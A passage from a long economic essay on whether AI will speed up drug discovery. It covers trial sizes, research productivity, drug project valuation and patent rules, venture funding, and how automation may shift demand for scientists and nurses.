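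CRISPR is a good example because, for much of those 25 years, what was missing seems to have been an idea. But it's easier to spot an overlooked idea after somebody has found it. Many clever ideas in biology have also failed, and a list of successes leaves those out.

The fourth step answers part of the objection about waiting. Even if every drug takes more than a decade, a world that starts ten times as many good drugs a year will eventually finish ten times as many a year, though the first patients still have to wait. But ten times as many trials need roughly ten times as many patients and ten times as much money, unless each trial becomes smaller. Jones's model holds the budget fixed, so it doesn't allow for this.

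Amodei expects trials to shrink. He argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and that drugs with large effects get through much faster, as the COVID-19 vaccines did. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo replies that a drug with a better chance of success won't necessarily have a faster trial. Her example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Researchers can test osteoporosis drugs in an unusually good animal model, and 83.7% of the Phase III trials succeed, compared with about 58% for all diseases. The trials still typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people and follow them for three to five years, because fractures are rare and researchers have to wait for enough of them.

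Teslo is right about the chance of success, but Amodei's argument is mainly about the size of the effect, which does change how long a trial takes. By a standard formula, a trial needs about 840 fractures to show reliably that a drug lowers the fracture rate by a fifth, but only about 90 to show that it halves the rate. A trial of a much more effective drug could therefore be much smaller or shorter. The COVID-19 vaccine trials produced evidence within months partly because the vaccines had large effects, but also because the trials had tens of thousands of volunteers and the virus was infecting people everywhere. Fractures won't accumulate that quickly in a trial of any drug, and a short trial can't show whether a drug is safe to take for 20 years.

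Another objection is that the data for many diseases don't exist yet. *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, an August 2026 article in Transformer, notes that AlphaFold learned from a huge, clean collection of protein structures that biologists had built over decades. Nothing similar exists for cancer. Measuring everything inside a tumour cell kills it, so researchers can't watch the same cell evolve. Amodei would reply that AI can invent better ways to measure cells, which is the kind of discovery he expects AI to speed up most.

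Constantin (2026), in *Can AI cure cancer?*, reports that Amodei told investors in Anthropic's share offering that AI could cure cancer within a decade, and that doctors called the timeline impossible. As a chief executive selling shares, he had a reason to be optimistic, but he had made much the same forecast two years earlier. Drug company executives tend to describe slower progress. Pfizer's chief scientific officer, Chris Boshoff, says AI is "creeping into everything we are doing every day", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

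### Ideas are getting harder to find

Research has needed increasing effort to keep the same pace. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found similar declines in research productivity in farming, medicine and the economy as a whole. The usual explanation is that researchers make the easier discoveries first, though the growing amount that each scientist has to learn probably contributes too. OpenAI estimates that the cost of developing a drug doubles roughly every nine years.

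At that rate, a 2.25-fold speed-up would offset only about ten years of rising costs. A tenfold speed-up would offset about 30 years' worth, but that gain could disappear quickly, because faster research would also exhaust the easy discoveries sooner.

Suppose the research budget stays fixed and the cost of further progress doubles with every nine years' worth of progress at today's pace. If AI made research ten times as productive overnight, the next ten years would bring about 28 years' worth of progress, rather than the 100 that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring. Research would slow to its old pace after about 12 years.

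This calculation probably overstates the problem. Drug costs have also risen because regulators ask for more evidence and new drugs have to beat better existing ones, so the nine years reflect more than how hard ideas are to find. AI would also keep improving instead of making a single jump. New tools can make later discoveries easier too, which Jones's model allows for. But Amodei's argument requires the speed-up to last for most of a decade, and the historical evidence suggests AI would have to keep improving just to maintain it.

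### Is research the best use of AI?

Epoch AI questions whether research will be the main source of AI's value. Between 1988 and 2022, output per hour of work in the US grew by about 1.9% a year. Epoch AI estimates that private and public research together contributed about 0.4 percentage points of that, or roughly a fifth. About half came from giving workers more equipment and buildings, and much of the rest came from things like better management and learning on the job.

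The US economy also spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour. Epoch AI therefore expects automating ordinary work to create far more value than automating research. It agrees that AI that only automated research would be very valuable and would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. But AI that could do a researcher's whole job could also do most other jobs, so Epoch AI expects many ordinary jobs to be automated first.

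Jones takes nearly the opposite view in his talk. He argues that new ideas account for most of the rise in living standards since 1870, so AI's most important economic effect could arguably be on research. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as research. A factory manager who finds a better way to arrange the machines has had a new idea, but it won't appear in the official research figures. Productivity figures also miss some of the benefits of research. A drug that gives retired people five more healthy years may add little to output per hour, but most people would still consider it very valuable.

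The events of 2026 fit only part of Epoch AI's predicted order. AI solved famous problems in theoretical computer science in the same autumn that the strongest models failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee. In fields that need only a computer, AI seems to be automating research sooner than much ordinary office work. Epoch AI's order looks much more plausible for laboratory science, where people still wash the bacteria and load the robots.

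### Can AI get round the slow tasks?

Amodei, Jones and Epoch AI all accept that there are limits to what intelligence alone can do. They disagree mainly about how much of the slow work that now needs people, patients and time AI will take over or make unnecessary, and how soon. Amodei describes AI as a "virtual biologist" that does nearly everything biologists do, which in Jones's terms makes ρ very small. Jones leaves the value of ρ open, but says that if more than half of human research tasks can't be done on a computer, even Amodei's millions of geniuses won't speed up research tenfold. Epoch AI thinks AI will eventually do almost all of the tasks, but by then will also have transformed the rest of the economy.

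When an AI model tells a technician which vial to pick up, the technician still has to do the physical work. Robots may take over that work, and today's closed loops are early evidence that they can in some fields. Amodei also expects AI to find ways around other limits over time, such as laboratory methods that replace animal experiments, or simulations that predict what a drug will do in people. Jones's calculation can't capture this because its list of tasks is fixed. For example, if a reliable blood test replaced a five-year wait for fractures, it would remove the bottleneck without anyone doing the old task faster.

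Such a change can take years. Researchers wanted regulators to accept bone density, which a scan can measure, as a stand-in for fractures in osteoporosis trials. Teslo reports that the effort took 12 years, and that the science didn't cause the delay. The trial data were scattered among different companies, no company had much reason to pay for something its rivals could use for free, and the approval process was long and opaque. AI could have made the analysis much faster, but somebody would still have had to persuade the companies to share their data.

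## Would faster drug development attract more investment?

Companies judge a drug project much as they judged the bone density evidence, by how much of the benefit they will receive and how soon. Faster development lets them earn revenue sooner, which should make more projects worth starting. But competition and price limits can greatly reduce that gain.

### What a drug project is worth

To value a project, a company estimates the drug's yearly sales, subtracts the cost of making and selling it, and adjusts the remaining profit for time and risk:

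value today = chance of approval × discounted profits − discounted development costs

Discounting allows for the cost of capital. At a discount rate of 10%, $1.10 in a year's time is worth $1 today.

Suppose a company starts work on a drug that would go on sale in 12 years and bring in $1 billion a year for the 12 years after that. While the drug is on sale, the company has exclusivity, meaning that patents or regulations keep copies off the market. For simplicity, assume that sales stop when exclusivity ends. The first $1 billion arrives 13 years from now and is worth about $290 million today. The last arrives after 24 years and is worth about $100 million today.

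| | Sales start after | Exclusivity | Value of sales today |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual speed | 12 years | 12 years | $2.2 billion |
| Three years faster | 9 years | 12 years | $2.9 billion |
| Faster, with longer exclusivity | 9 years | 15 years | $3.2 billion |

Starting sales three years earlier adds a third to their present value, as much as raising the chance of approval from 6% to 8%. The gain depends on the discount rate, and at 5% it would be only 16%.

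Suppose the company keeps 40% of sales as profit and the project has a 6% chance of reaching the market. At the usual speed, the expected profit is worth $52 million today. The company should start only if it expects to spend less than that on development, allowing for the good chance that the project will fail early and cost little. Earlier sales raise the limit to $69 million, and longer exclusivity raises it to $77 million. A project with an expected cost of $60 million would therefore become a good investment if development took three years less than usual. Cheaper trials would also bring more projects under the limit.

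### Why patent rules reduce the gain

A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies almost always file before they start trials in people. Slower trials therefore leave less time to sell the drug under patent. Since 1984, patent term restoration has given back some of the lost time.

FDA's *Small Business Assistance* explains the calculation. The company gets back half of the time it spent on trials and all of the time the FDA spent on its review, up to a maximum of five years. The extension also can't leave the drug with more than 14 years of patent life after approval. This makes delay less costly, so it also makes speed less valuable. If neither maximum applies, the benefit of saving a year depends on where the company saves it:

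| Where the company saves a year | Extra exclusivity |
| --- | --- |
| Discovery, before it files the patent | None |
| Animal tests, after filing but before trials | One year |
| Trials in people | Half a year |
| FDA review | None |

In the example, suppose the company files its patent in year 4, so the patent expires in year 24. A drug approved in year 12 has 12 years left, and restoration can raise that to 14. A drug approved in year 9 has 15 years left and gets no extension. The faster drug therefore gains one year of exclusivity instead of three, and the value of the added exclusivity falls from about $340 million to $100 million.

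Drugs made from living cells, called biologics, also get 12 years of US exclusivity from the date of approval, however long the trials took. Faster development lengthens a biologic's exclusivity only if its patents would outlast those 12 years. In all of these cases, the company still benefits from selling its drug sooner. Earlier sales are the main benefit of faster discovery, since much of the time AI saves in discovery comes before the company files its patent.

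### Do long trials put companies off?

If delay deters companies, some useful drugs must be missing because they would have taken too long to develop. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) looked for signs of this in cancer research. Cancer trials usually have to show that a drug helps patients live longer, so they take longer when patients have a good chance of surviving. A company paid for a three-year trial in men whose prostate cancer had spread, while the US government's National Cancer Institute paid for an 18-year trial in men whose cancer hadn't spread.

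The economists matched trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival records for 201 groups of patients, most of them defined by one type of cancer at one stage. There were nearly 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread to distant parts of the body, which had a five-year survival rate of about 10%, and just over 6,000 for cancers that hadn't spread, which had a rate of about 70%. Only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. On average, groups with a survival rate 10 percentage points higher had about 9% fewer trials.

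Early cancers might offer fewer scientific opportunities, so Budish and colleagues ran two further tests. One used leukaemias and lymphomas, where companies can often measure blood cell counts as a surrogate for survival. Among these cancers, those with higher survival rates didn't have fewer trials. Patients seem to have benefited too. According to the American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015), survival improved between 1973 and 2003 for both the more and the less deadly blood cancers, while in other cancers it improved mostly for the deadliest.

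The other test compared publicly and privately funded trials. Both kinds were more common for patients with poor survival, but the pattern was much stronger among privately funded trials. Governments also prefer quick results, so only the difference between the two is evidence of a problem specific to companies.

Budish and colleagues estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long development times. At $100,000 per year of life, that is a loss of $89 billion for one year's patients.

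The evidence that delay deters companies from investing is fairly strong, but the size of the effect is less certain. Counting trials gives a trial of 30 patients the same weight as one of 3,000, and blood cancers differ from other cancers in ways besides trial length. The study also can't separate the effect of patents from the effect of impatience among managers and investors. If impatience is the main cause, longer exclusivity would help less than shorter trials.

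This suggests that AI could attract more new research by finding a reliable surrogate measure for early cancer than by designing molecules faster. Shortening discovery by a year or two makes little difference to a project that still needs an 18-year trial.

### Would more money produce more drugs?

A larger market raises a drug's value in much the same way as earlier sales do. Acemoglu and Linn, in *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), used the ageing of the US baby boom to measure how companies respond to changes in market size. They worked out which age groups used each type of drug, then calculated how the potential market changed as those groups grew or shrank. They used population changes because a good new drug creates its own market, so simply comparing sales with the number of new drugs would have been misleading.

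Acemoglu and Linn found that when the potential market for a type of drug grew by 1%, the number of new non-generic drugs rose by about 4%. Actual sales also grew by about 4%, which makes the large increase in new drugs more plausible. They also found that research responds to expected changes in the market 10 to 20 years ahead.

*Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2015) used newer data and methods and found a much weaker response. It estimated that 1% more expected revenue produces 0.23% more new drugs. On average, the industry needed another $2.5 billion in revenue for each additional drug.

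In the example, developing a drug three years faster raises the value of its sales by a third. Acemoglu and Linn's result implies that this increase would lead to about 33% more new drugs, while the estimate by Dubois and colleagues implies about 7%. Both figures are rough because they treat earlier sales as if they were larger sales, and neither includes the savings from cheaper development. The lower figure seems a safer starting point because it comes from a later study designed to improve on the earlier methods. It also fits better with the limited number of patients and trial sites.

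### Rivals, prices and queues

A company that speeds up by three years keeps the whole benefit only if its rivals don't speed up too. In 2022, Bristol Myers Squibb won approval for Sotyktu, a psoriasis pill that blocks the protein TYK2. Takeda's zasocitinib blocks the same protein. *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (Gardner, 2026) reports that zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of more than a third of patients after 16 weeks, more than twice the share on Sotyktu. If zasocitinib wins approval in early 2027, Sotyktu will have had less than five years as the only TYK2 pill for psoriasis.

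This kind of competition gives patients a better drug and perhaps a lower price, but it makes the first company's drug less valuable. Suppose the example drug launches three years early, but AI also helps a rival to launch five years later and take half of its sales. The drug's value falls from $2.9 billion to about $2.2 billion, which was its value at the usual speed without a rival. AI could make such cases more common, because it is especially good at designing better molecules for known targets.

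Santoro argues that AI investment has already crowded into molecule design, where so many firms can do the work that competition pushes down their returns. He counts some 150 firms applying AI to small-molecule design by 2022. He thinks a company that could predict which drugs will work in patients would capture far more value. Investors also crowd into the same diseases. Cancer and immune disease account for more than 40% of the biotech money raised, according to *Cancer, immune drugmakers dominate VC funding so far in 2026* (Wu 2026). Both fields have many patients, so the concentration isn't necessarily a mistake, but it makes races between companies more likely.

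Limits on prices can also reduce the value of speed. The Inflation Reduction Act, a US law of 2022, lets Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, negotiate lower prices for some of the drugs it spends most on. As Congress passed it, the lower price could start about nine years after approval for a pill and 13 for a biologic. The clock starts at approval, so a faster trial doesn't give the company more years at the full price. If the lower price halved sales from the tenth year, the fast drug with 15 years of exclusivity would be worth $2.8 billion instead of $3.2 billion. (Halving is a harsh assumption, since Medicare is only one buyer.)

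Health services in Europe often weigh a drug's price against its benefit before they agree to pay for it. If AI makes development cheaper, these buyers will have a good argument for paying less. Patients and taxpayers would then receive much of the saving, and drug companies would have less reason to expand research.

A large increase in drug candidates could also slow down everyone's trials. Suppose hospitals can recruit 1,000 patients a year with a certain disease, and companies run five trials of 200 patients each. If AI doubles the number of trials, recruiting for all ten takes two years instead of one. The extra year cuts the value of the fast drug from $2.9 billion to $2.6 billion, and that loss is more than a third of the value it gained from speed. Companies could pay hospitals more to recruit for their trials first, but that wouldn't increase the number of patients available.

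### Where the money has gone

Venture capital, which funds young companies in return for shares, has recovered. *Biotech startup funding gap widens despite rebound in VC investment* (Wu, 2026) reports that the total for the first half of 2026 was the highest for any first half since 2022, but that industry watchers worried small startups were being left behind. In Britain, biotech venture funding in the third quarter was 44% higher than a year earlier, according to Healthcare Today's *Biotech venture capital heads for record year* (2026), but later rounds of funding remained thin and no companies listed on the stock market. The lack of listings could become a problem, because venture investors usually need a listing or a sale of the company to get their money back and invest it again.

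AI's share of this funding is hard to measure because there is no agreed definition of an AI drug company. IntuitionLabs cites a July 2026 estimate by BCC Research of more than $2 billion in recent investment. But Dogum's *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026* reports that Isomorphic Labs, the drug design company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, raised $5 billion on its own in 2026. BCC Research's examples also include Kailera, which is better known for obesity drugs it licensed from a Chinese company than for AI.

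Individual deals show the direction of investment more clearly. Chai Discovery, which uses AI to design antibodies, raised $400 million in July 2026, two years after its founding. The same month, Fidler (2026) reported in *Dimension restocks with $800M to capitalize on AI’s ‘rapid ascent’* that Dimension, a venture firm that invests where technology and biotech meet, had a new $800 million fund.

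Deals with large drug companies need more careful reading, because the headline figure includes payments that the AI company may never receive:

| Deal | Cash upfront or received | Headline total | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lilly with Insilico, 2026 | $115 million | $2.75 billion | 4% |
| Lilly and Novartis with Isomorphic, 2024 | $82.5 million | Nearly $3 billion | 3% |
| Recursion's partnerships, to late 2024 | About $450 million | $20 billion | 2% |

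The rest is milestone payments, which typically depend on a drug passing a trial, winning approval or reaching a sales target. If all of Insilico's remaining $2.6 billion depended on approval, with the usual 8% chance of getting there from Phase I, it would be worth about $210 million before discounting. This is a rough estimate, because early milestones are more likely to be reached than approval, and sales targets are less likely. Still, a company with a "$2.75 billion deal" may have received little more than the cost of a few mid-sized trials.

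Robotic laboratories are also attracting money. In January 2026, Lilly and the chipmaker Nvidia announced a joint AI laboratory backed by more than $1 billion over five years. Periodic Labs raised $300 million in 2025 to build AI-run laboratories for physics and materials. Lila Sciences, which plans similar laboratories for several sciences, had raised $550 million by October 2025. These totals also cover salaries and computing, so only part of the money goes to robots.

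Faster drug development doesn't explain all of this. IntuitionLabs cites an estimate that competition from copies will threaten up to $230 billion of US brand-name sales between 2025 and 2030, so drug companies would be looking for new products even without AI. Investors may also be paying for speed that they expect but haven't yet seen. That would fit Acemoglu and Linn's finding that research moves years ahead of the market, but the investors could also be wrong.

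### Who else would gain or pay?

Suppliers of robots, chemicals and computer chips would benefit first. A robot maker gets paid when it delivers the robot, whether or not the customer finds a drug. The risk to suppliers comes later, if laboratories that bought equipment during a boom stop ordering more.

Contract research firms, which run trials and laboratory work for drug companies, could gain or lose. If AI makes each trial 18% cheaper, total spending on trials rises by about 7% if companies run 30% more of them, but falls by about 10% if they run only 10% more. A firm that charges by the hour for writing reports, which AI can now draft, is in a weaker position than one with good access to patients.

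Hospitals that run trials would have more customers and could charge higher fees, provided they can hire enough nurses. As care providers, hospitals would also benefit from drugs that keep people out of hospital, unless their income depends on how many beds they fill.

Insurers would have more new drugs to pay for, and the savings might go to somebody else. If a private American insurer pays for a 60-year-old to take a drug that prevents dementia, the patient will probably have moved to Medicare before the disease would have appeared. Private insurers therefore have only a weak reason to pay for prevention, an area where Budish and colleagues found very few trials.

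Pension funds that own shares in drug companies would gain, but they would also pay more in pensions because people would live longer. If people collect a pension for 22 years instead of 20, and the fund discounts at 4%, each pension costs about 6% more. Life insurers would benefit because they would pay out later. An insurer that sells both pensions and life insurance would be partly protected against the higher pension costs.

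### Would drug research compete with data centres?

Drug research and AI data centres both need investors who will wait years for uncertain returns. But early drug research relies heavily on venture capital, while the largest technology companies can fund data centres from profits and borrowing, so the two compete for money less directly than their size might suggest.

Some money may have moved towards biotech within venture capital. Barrie (2026), in *UK biotech poised for record VC year after maintaining recovery momentum*, reports that British biotech generally raised more in the third quarter even though UK venture funding fell overall. The figures cover only one quarter in one country, and they don't show that investors switched to biotech from other sectors.

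AI companies are also putting their own money into biology. Anthropic bought one of the 35 companies in Dimension's portfolio, and Alphabet owns Isomorphic. They have a commercial reason, since customers in the drug industry would use their models. They may also want to show what the spending on AI is for. *Must AI cure cancer?* reports that, according to Goldman Sachs, drug discovery comes up more than any other social benefit when investors discuss whether AI justifies its cost.

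If borrowing for data centres pushed up the return that investors demand everywhere, drug projects would lose more value than most because their sales are so many years away. At a discount rate of 12% instead of 10%, the example drug's sales are worth $1.6 billion at the usual speed and $2.2 billion if they start three years earlier. A two-point rise would therefore cancel the whole benefit of starting earlier. That would be a large rise, but it illustrates how an AI boom could make drug research both faster and harder to finance.

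A shortage of trial patients will probably limit drug development more than a shortage of capital. If trials can't recruit more patients, extra money may mostly raise the price of running trials. IntuitionLabs puts the drug industry's research spending at $200 billion to $250 billion a year, so a 10% increase would take $20 billion to $25 billion, a small amount for world capital markets. Jones puts all research and development at only about 3% of the economy.

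### Why the value of longer lives isn't profit

The strongest economic case for faster drug development rests mainly on the value of longer lives, not on drug company shares. Murphy and Topel (2006), in *The Value of Health and Longevity*, estimated that value from how much people would be willing to pay to live longer. Their measure counts free time and enjoyment of life as well as income. In one illustration, a year of life for a man earning $45,000 is worth more than $180,000.

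The economists Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel calculated that permanently reducing US cancer deaths by 1% would be worth nearly $500 billion to present and future Americans, and that a cure would be worth about $50 trillion. Progress against one disease also makes progress against others more valuable, because someone who survives a heart attack has more to gain from a cancer drug. By comparison, Goldman Sachs expects AI to create $80 billion to $400 billion of value for the whole drug industry over ten years.

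Most of the value of a longer life goes to the person who lives it. A patient might be willing to pay $1 million for a cure that costs $100,000, and the company can't collect the difference. After exclusivity ends, copies lower the price, but patients keep benefiting for decades. Budish and colleagues cite estimates that drug companies capture 2% to 20% of the value of their innovations. At those rates, companies would capture $10 billion to $100 billion of the $500 billion value of a 1% fall in cancer deaths.

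These estimates value a year of a rich person's life more than a year of a poor person's, because people with higher incomes are willing to pay more for it. Profit can also overstate a treatment's value. Murphy and Topel point out that when insurers pay the bill, patients may use treatments whose benefits are far smaller than their costs. This rewards companies for inventing expensive treatments rather than cheaper ones.

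However fast AI makes development, companies will still turn down some projects that would be well worth their cost to society. Budish and colleagues give the example of testing whether a particular pattern of exercise prevents heart disease. The trial could save many lives, but nobody can patent the exercise, so a government or a charity would have to pay for it.

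## Where would scientists and other skilled people go?

Extra research needs people as well as funding. Automation could reduce the work available to scientists, because each experiment would need fewer people, or increase it, because more experiments would be worth running if each cost less.

### Would there be enough extra experiments?

Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 experiments a year. Each one takes four hours of staff time, at $50 an hour, and $100 of materials, so it costs $300. Automation halves the staff time, cutting the cost to $200 (ignoring the price of the robots).

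| | Experiments | Staff hours | Budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before automation | 1,000 | 4,000 | $300,000 |
| After, with the same budget | 1,500 | 3,000 | $300,000 |
| After, with the same staff | 2,000 | 4,000 | $400,000 |
| After, with three times the experiments | 3,000 | 6,000 | $600,000 |

On the same budget, the laboratory runs 50% more experiments with 25% fewer staff hours. Employment rises only if the number of experiments more than doubles, which would require raising the budget by more than a third.

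It isn't obvious that anyone would pay for so many drugs. Estimates by Dubois and colleagues and by Acemoglu and Linn imply that developing drugs three years faster would produce only 7% to 33% more of them. But companies can also run far more experiments for each drug. The GPT-5 campaign tested tens of thousands of mixtures, and its paper still had 52 authors.

AlphaFold comes close to a real test, because it made one kind of laboratory work look unnecessary. Structural biologists had spent a lot of time and money working out the shapes of proteins by experiment. In July 2021, they got predicted shapes for hundreds of thousands of proteins. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that researchers still solve structures by experiment at almost the same rate, apparently with help from the predictions. Basic research on proteins that had no known structure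 before AlphaFold grew by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins that had one. Early drug development hasn't yet shown a similar increase. These figures measure research rather than jobs, so laboratories could be solving about as many structures as before with fewer people.

Job prospects should be better for people whose work AI barely shortens. If a research nurse spends five hours with each trial patient, and AI doesn't change that, more patients mean more work for nurses. A boom in drug candidates could therefore raise demand for nurses and trial doctors more than for the chemists who design the drugs.

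### Why money can't quickly buy more scientists

If the number of experiments grew enough, laboratories might struggle to hire. Scientists need years of training, so when a field gets more money, employers compete for the people already in it and pay goes up. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that US government research spending raised pay in this way, particularly for physicists, aeronautical engineers and others in defence-related fields.

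If a budget that covers only salaries grows by 10% and pay rises by 3%, the money buys about 6.8% more work. An estimate of 10% more work would be 47% too high. Goolsbee thinks the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30% to 50% too high because of rising wages.

Employers that receive none of the new money also have to pay the higher wages. For example, a boom in drug research would make it more expensive for a charity to hire scientists to test whether exercise prevents heart disease.

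The supply of scientists should also be slow to shrink when demand falls. If automation reduced the demand for biologists, few of them could retrain quickly, so much of the harm would probably be lower pay rather than lost jobs. But automation could be most useful where people are hardest to hire, because a laboratory that can't find another chemist may be able to buy a robot.

### What it costs to change field

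Growing fields can also recruit people from other fields, but this is difficult because of what Jones calls the burden of knowledge. As discoveries accumulate, each researcher can master only a shrinking share of them. In 2025, Hill and colleagues found that the further a paper or patent was from its authors' earlier work, the less likely it was to have a large impact. This "pivot penalty" was steeper in the 2010s than in the 1970s.

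People can face a penalty for changing fields even before their careers begin. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) studied 171,347 applications to PhD programmes at one large US university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant wanted to study something different from their previous degree. With grades and other characteristics held equal, an average change of subject lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a baseline of 15%. Lowering an applicant's grade average by 0.06 points on a four-point scale would have about the same effect.

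Finishing seems to be the larger problem. Among students who enrolled, those who had made an average change were about 11% less likely to graduate at any given time. They published about as much as the others and were cited about as often, and there was no sign that a few of them made up for the lower graduation rate with exceptional work.

Money alone may not persuade people to move. Xiang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that scientists tend to avoid large changes of topic even when offered substantial grants to make them.

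AI might make it easier to move between fields. Language models are trained on text about every field, so a chemist who moves into immunology can ask one thousands of basic questions without embarrassment. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, expect tools that find and summarise papers to ease the burden of knowledge. But Hill and colleagues' evidence suggests that people who move also lose their reputation and professional contacts, which a chatbot can't replace. In the PhD applications, a recommendation letter from someone in the new field seemed to remove about three-quarters of the admission penalty, though in the main analysis that result could have been due to chance. Newcomers are also worse at noticing when the model is wrong, so checking its answers takes up some of the time they save on learning.

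So far, there is little sign that AI is turning scientists into generalists. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026) examined statements of who did what in 117,211 papers published in *PLOS ONE* between 2018 and 2025, and grouped the work into six areas, such as ideas, writing, and data and coding. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the average author was gradually contributing to more areas. The trend then reversed, and by 2025 the average author contributed to 0.08 fewer areas than in 2022, out of an average of about 3.2.

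The change is tiny, equivalent to about eight fewer contributions across ten papers with ten authors each. It came almost entirely from teams whose exact members hadn't published together before. Bianchini and Coroama also had no comparison group, because ChatGPT became available to everyone at once. Their data also wouldn't show whether a statistician who does only the statistics on every paper now works in more fields than before.

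### Which industries get the ablest people?

In *The Allocation of Talent*, Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1991) argue that very able people look for work in which they can apply their ability on a large scale. Where they go depends on how well each industry rewards ability, how large its market is and how much of their output they can keep.

A closed loop lets one scientist direct many more experiments, which makes small differences in skill more valuable. Suppose a scientist chooses experiments 5% better than the next candidate for the job, and a typical experiment is worth $1,000. If the scientist directs 100 experiments a year, the extra skill is worth $5,000. If robots let the scientist direct 10,000, it is worth $500,000. Employers with large robotic laboratories would therefore have reason to outbid universities for the best person, even if the second-best is almost as good. If AI takes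 over the choice of experiments, this advantage shrinks, and the large rewards go to people who are better at choosing which questions to study.

Higher returns in drug research would attract some of these people, but AI companies are recruiting them too and can offer work that reaches even more people. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users by July 2025, so someone who slightly improves its model affects far more people than almost any laboratory scientist does.

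Whether society gains also depends on what the newcomers would otherwise have done. Murphy and colleagues distinguish between people who create wealth, for example by starting innovative firms, and "rent seekers", who only transfer it to themselves. Society probably gains when a physicist leaves a trading firm to work on malaria drugs, but it may not when one leaves a public malaria laboratory to design a tenth psoriasis pill. The drug industry also has rent-seeking jobs, such as finding legal ways to delay cheap copies, and higher drug profits would raise the pay for those too.

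Their evidence was that countries where more students chose engineering grew faster, while countries where more chose law grew more slowly. This fits the argument but doesn't prove it, since fast growth may also give students more reason to become engineers.

### Do AI projects employ more people or fewer?

Hosseinioun, Uzzi and Fosse (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, studied proposals to a large international funding agency, including rejected ones. They used keywords and a language model to identify which proposals involved AI and what it was for, then compared the budgets, teams and later publications of AI projects with those of other projects. The AI projects devoted a larger share of their resources to people, had larger teams and took on a broader range of tasks. Their scientific results were only modestly better, and most of the improvement was among the most successful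 projects.

That looks like the expansion effect, in which AI leads scientists to attempt more rather than hire fewer people. But AI may not have caused the larger teams, because ambitious researchers may be more likely both to use AI and to want a lot of staff.

AI projects also receive larger grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research* (2026) reports that 15.9% of NIH-funded projects in the 2025 financial year involved AI, and that their average award was $675,129, about 13% more than for other projects. The extra money, roughly $80,000 per project, could pay for a junior researcher or for computing, but the average award doesn't show which.

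Published papers point the other way. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) used a language model to search 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences and found 310,957, or 0.75%, that used AI. Scientists are "established" in this study once they have been the last author of a paper, the usual position for a project's leader, and "junior" until then.

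| Average per paper | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Junior scientists | 2.89 | 1.99 | −31% |
| Established scientists | 4.01 | 3.58 | −11% |

If every team shrank like this, the number of papers would have to rise by 45% for junior scientists to have as many places as before.

Both results could be right. A grant proposal includes technicians and engineers whom a paper may not list as authors. Most of the AI papers also predate ChatGPT, and analysing existing data with older machine learning takes fewer people than running new experiments.

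Scientists who use AI seem to have more successful careers. Hao and colleagues found that they published about three times as many papers a year as scientists who didn't use it, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI took an average of 7.3 years to lead a project, compared with 8.7 years for those who didn't.

These gaps probably exaggerate what AI does for a career. Hao and colleagues sorted the junior scientists by whether they had published any paper that used AI, and people who publish more have more chances to do so. If a random 0.75% of papers used AI, a scientist with 30 papers would have a 20% chance of having written at least one of them, compared with 7% for a scientist with 10. The AI users would look more productive even if AI were useless. A separate comparison of scientists with similar early careers still found that those who used AI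 were more productive and cited more, which makes it less likely that this effect explains the whole difference.

### Would scientists crowd into the same topics?

Scientists can change topics without changing jobs. Hao and colleagues measured how widely research was spread, using software that maps papers by how similar their content is. Batches of AI papers were spread 4.6% less widely than batches of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other, so more people were following the same popular work without building on one another's results.

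The AI papers were concentrated in areas with plenty of data. A biologist who wants to publish quickly has a good reason to pick a disease with a million scans rather than one with 200, and if thousands do the same, they will neglect the second disease. So far the effect on science as a whole must be small, because the AI papers were under 1% of the total, but it could become serious as that share grows.

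AlphaFold seems to have had the opposite effect, drawing basic research towards less-studied proteins. It gave researchers information about proteins where there had been none, whereas most of the tools in the *Nature* study needed existing data. Self-driving laboratories could also spread research out if people used them to collect data on neglected problems, but people could just as easily use them to run more experiments on popular ones.

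### The job market of 2025 and 2026

Large drug companies have been cutting jobs, but AI is only one possible reason. Merck and Novo Nordisk, for example, both had reasons to save money that were unrelated to AI. In July 2025, Merck said it would cut about 6,000 jobs as part of a plan to move money into new products before its best-selling cancer drug loses patent protection. Two months later, Novo Nordisk, facing stronger competition in obesity drugs, said it would cut about 9,000 of its 78,400 jobs.

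University scientists have faced a different problem, which is slow federal funding. Fierce Biotech's *Despite boosted funding, NIH still slow to award grants* (2026) describes an analysis by Jeremy Berg, a former director of an NIH institute. The NIH had awarded 2,546 new and competitively renewed grants for the year by early March 2024. It had awarded fewer by the same point in both 2025 and 2026, even though Congress had provided $49 billion for 2026. Berg attributes this partly to officials still screening proposals for fit with the agency's new priorities. Scientists who don't know whether their grant is coming will put off hiring a student, regardless of their views on AI.

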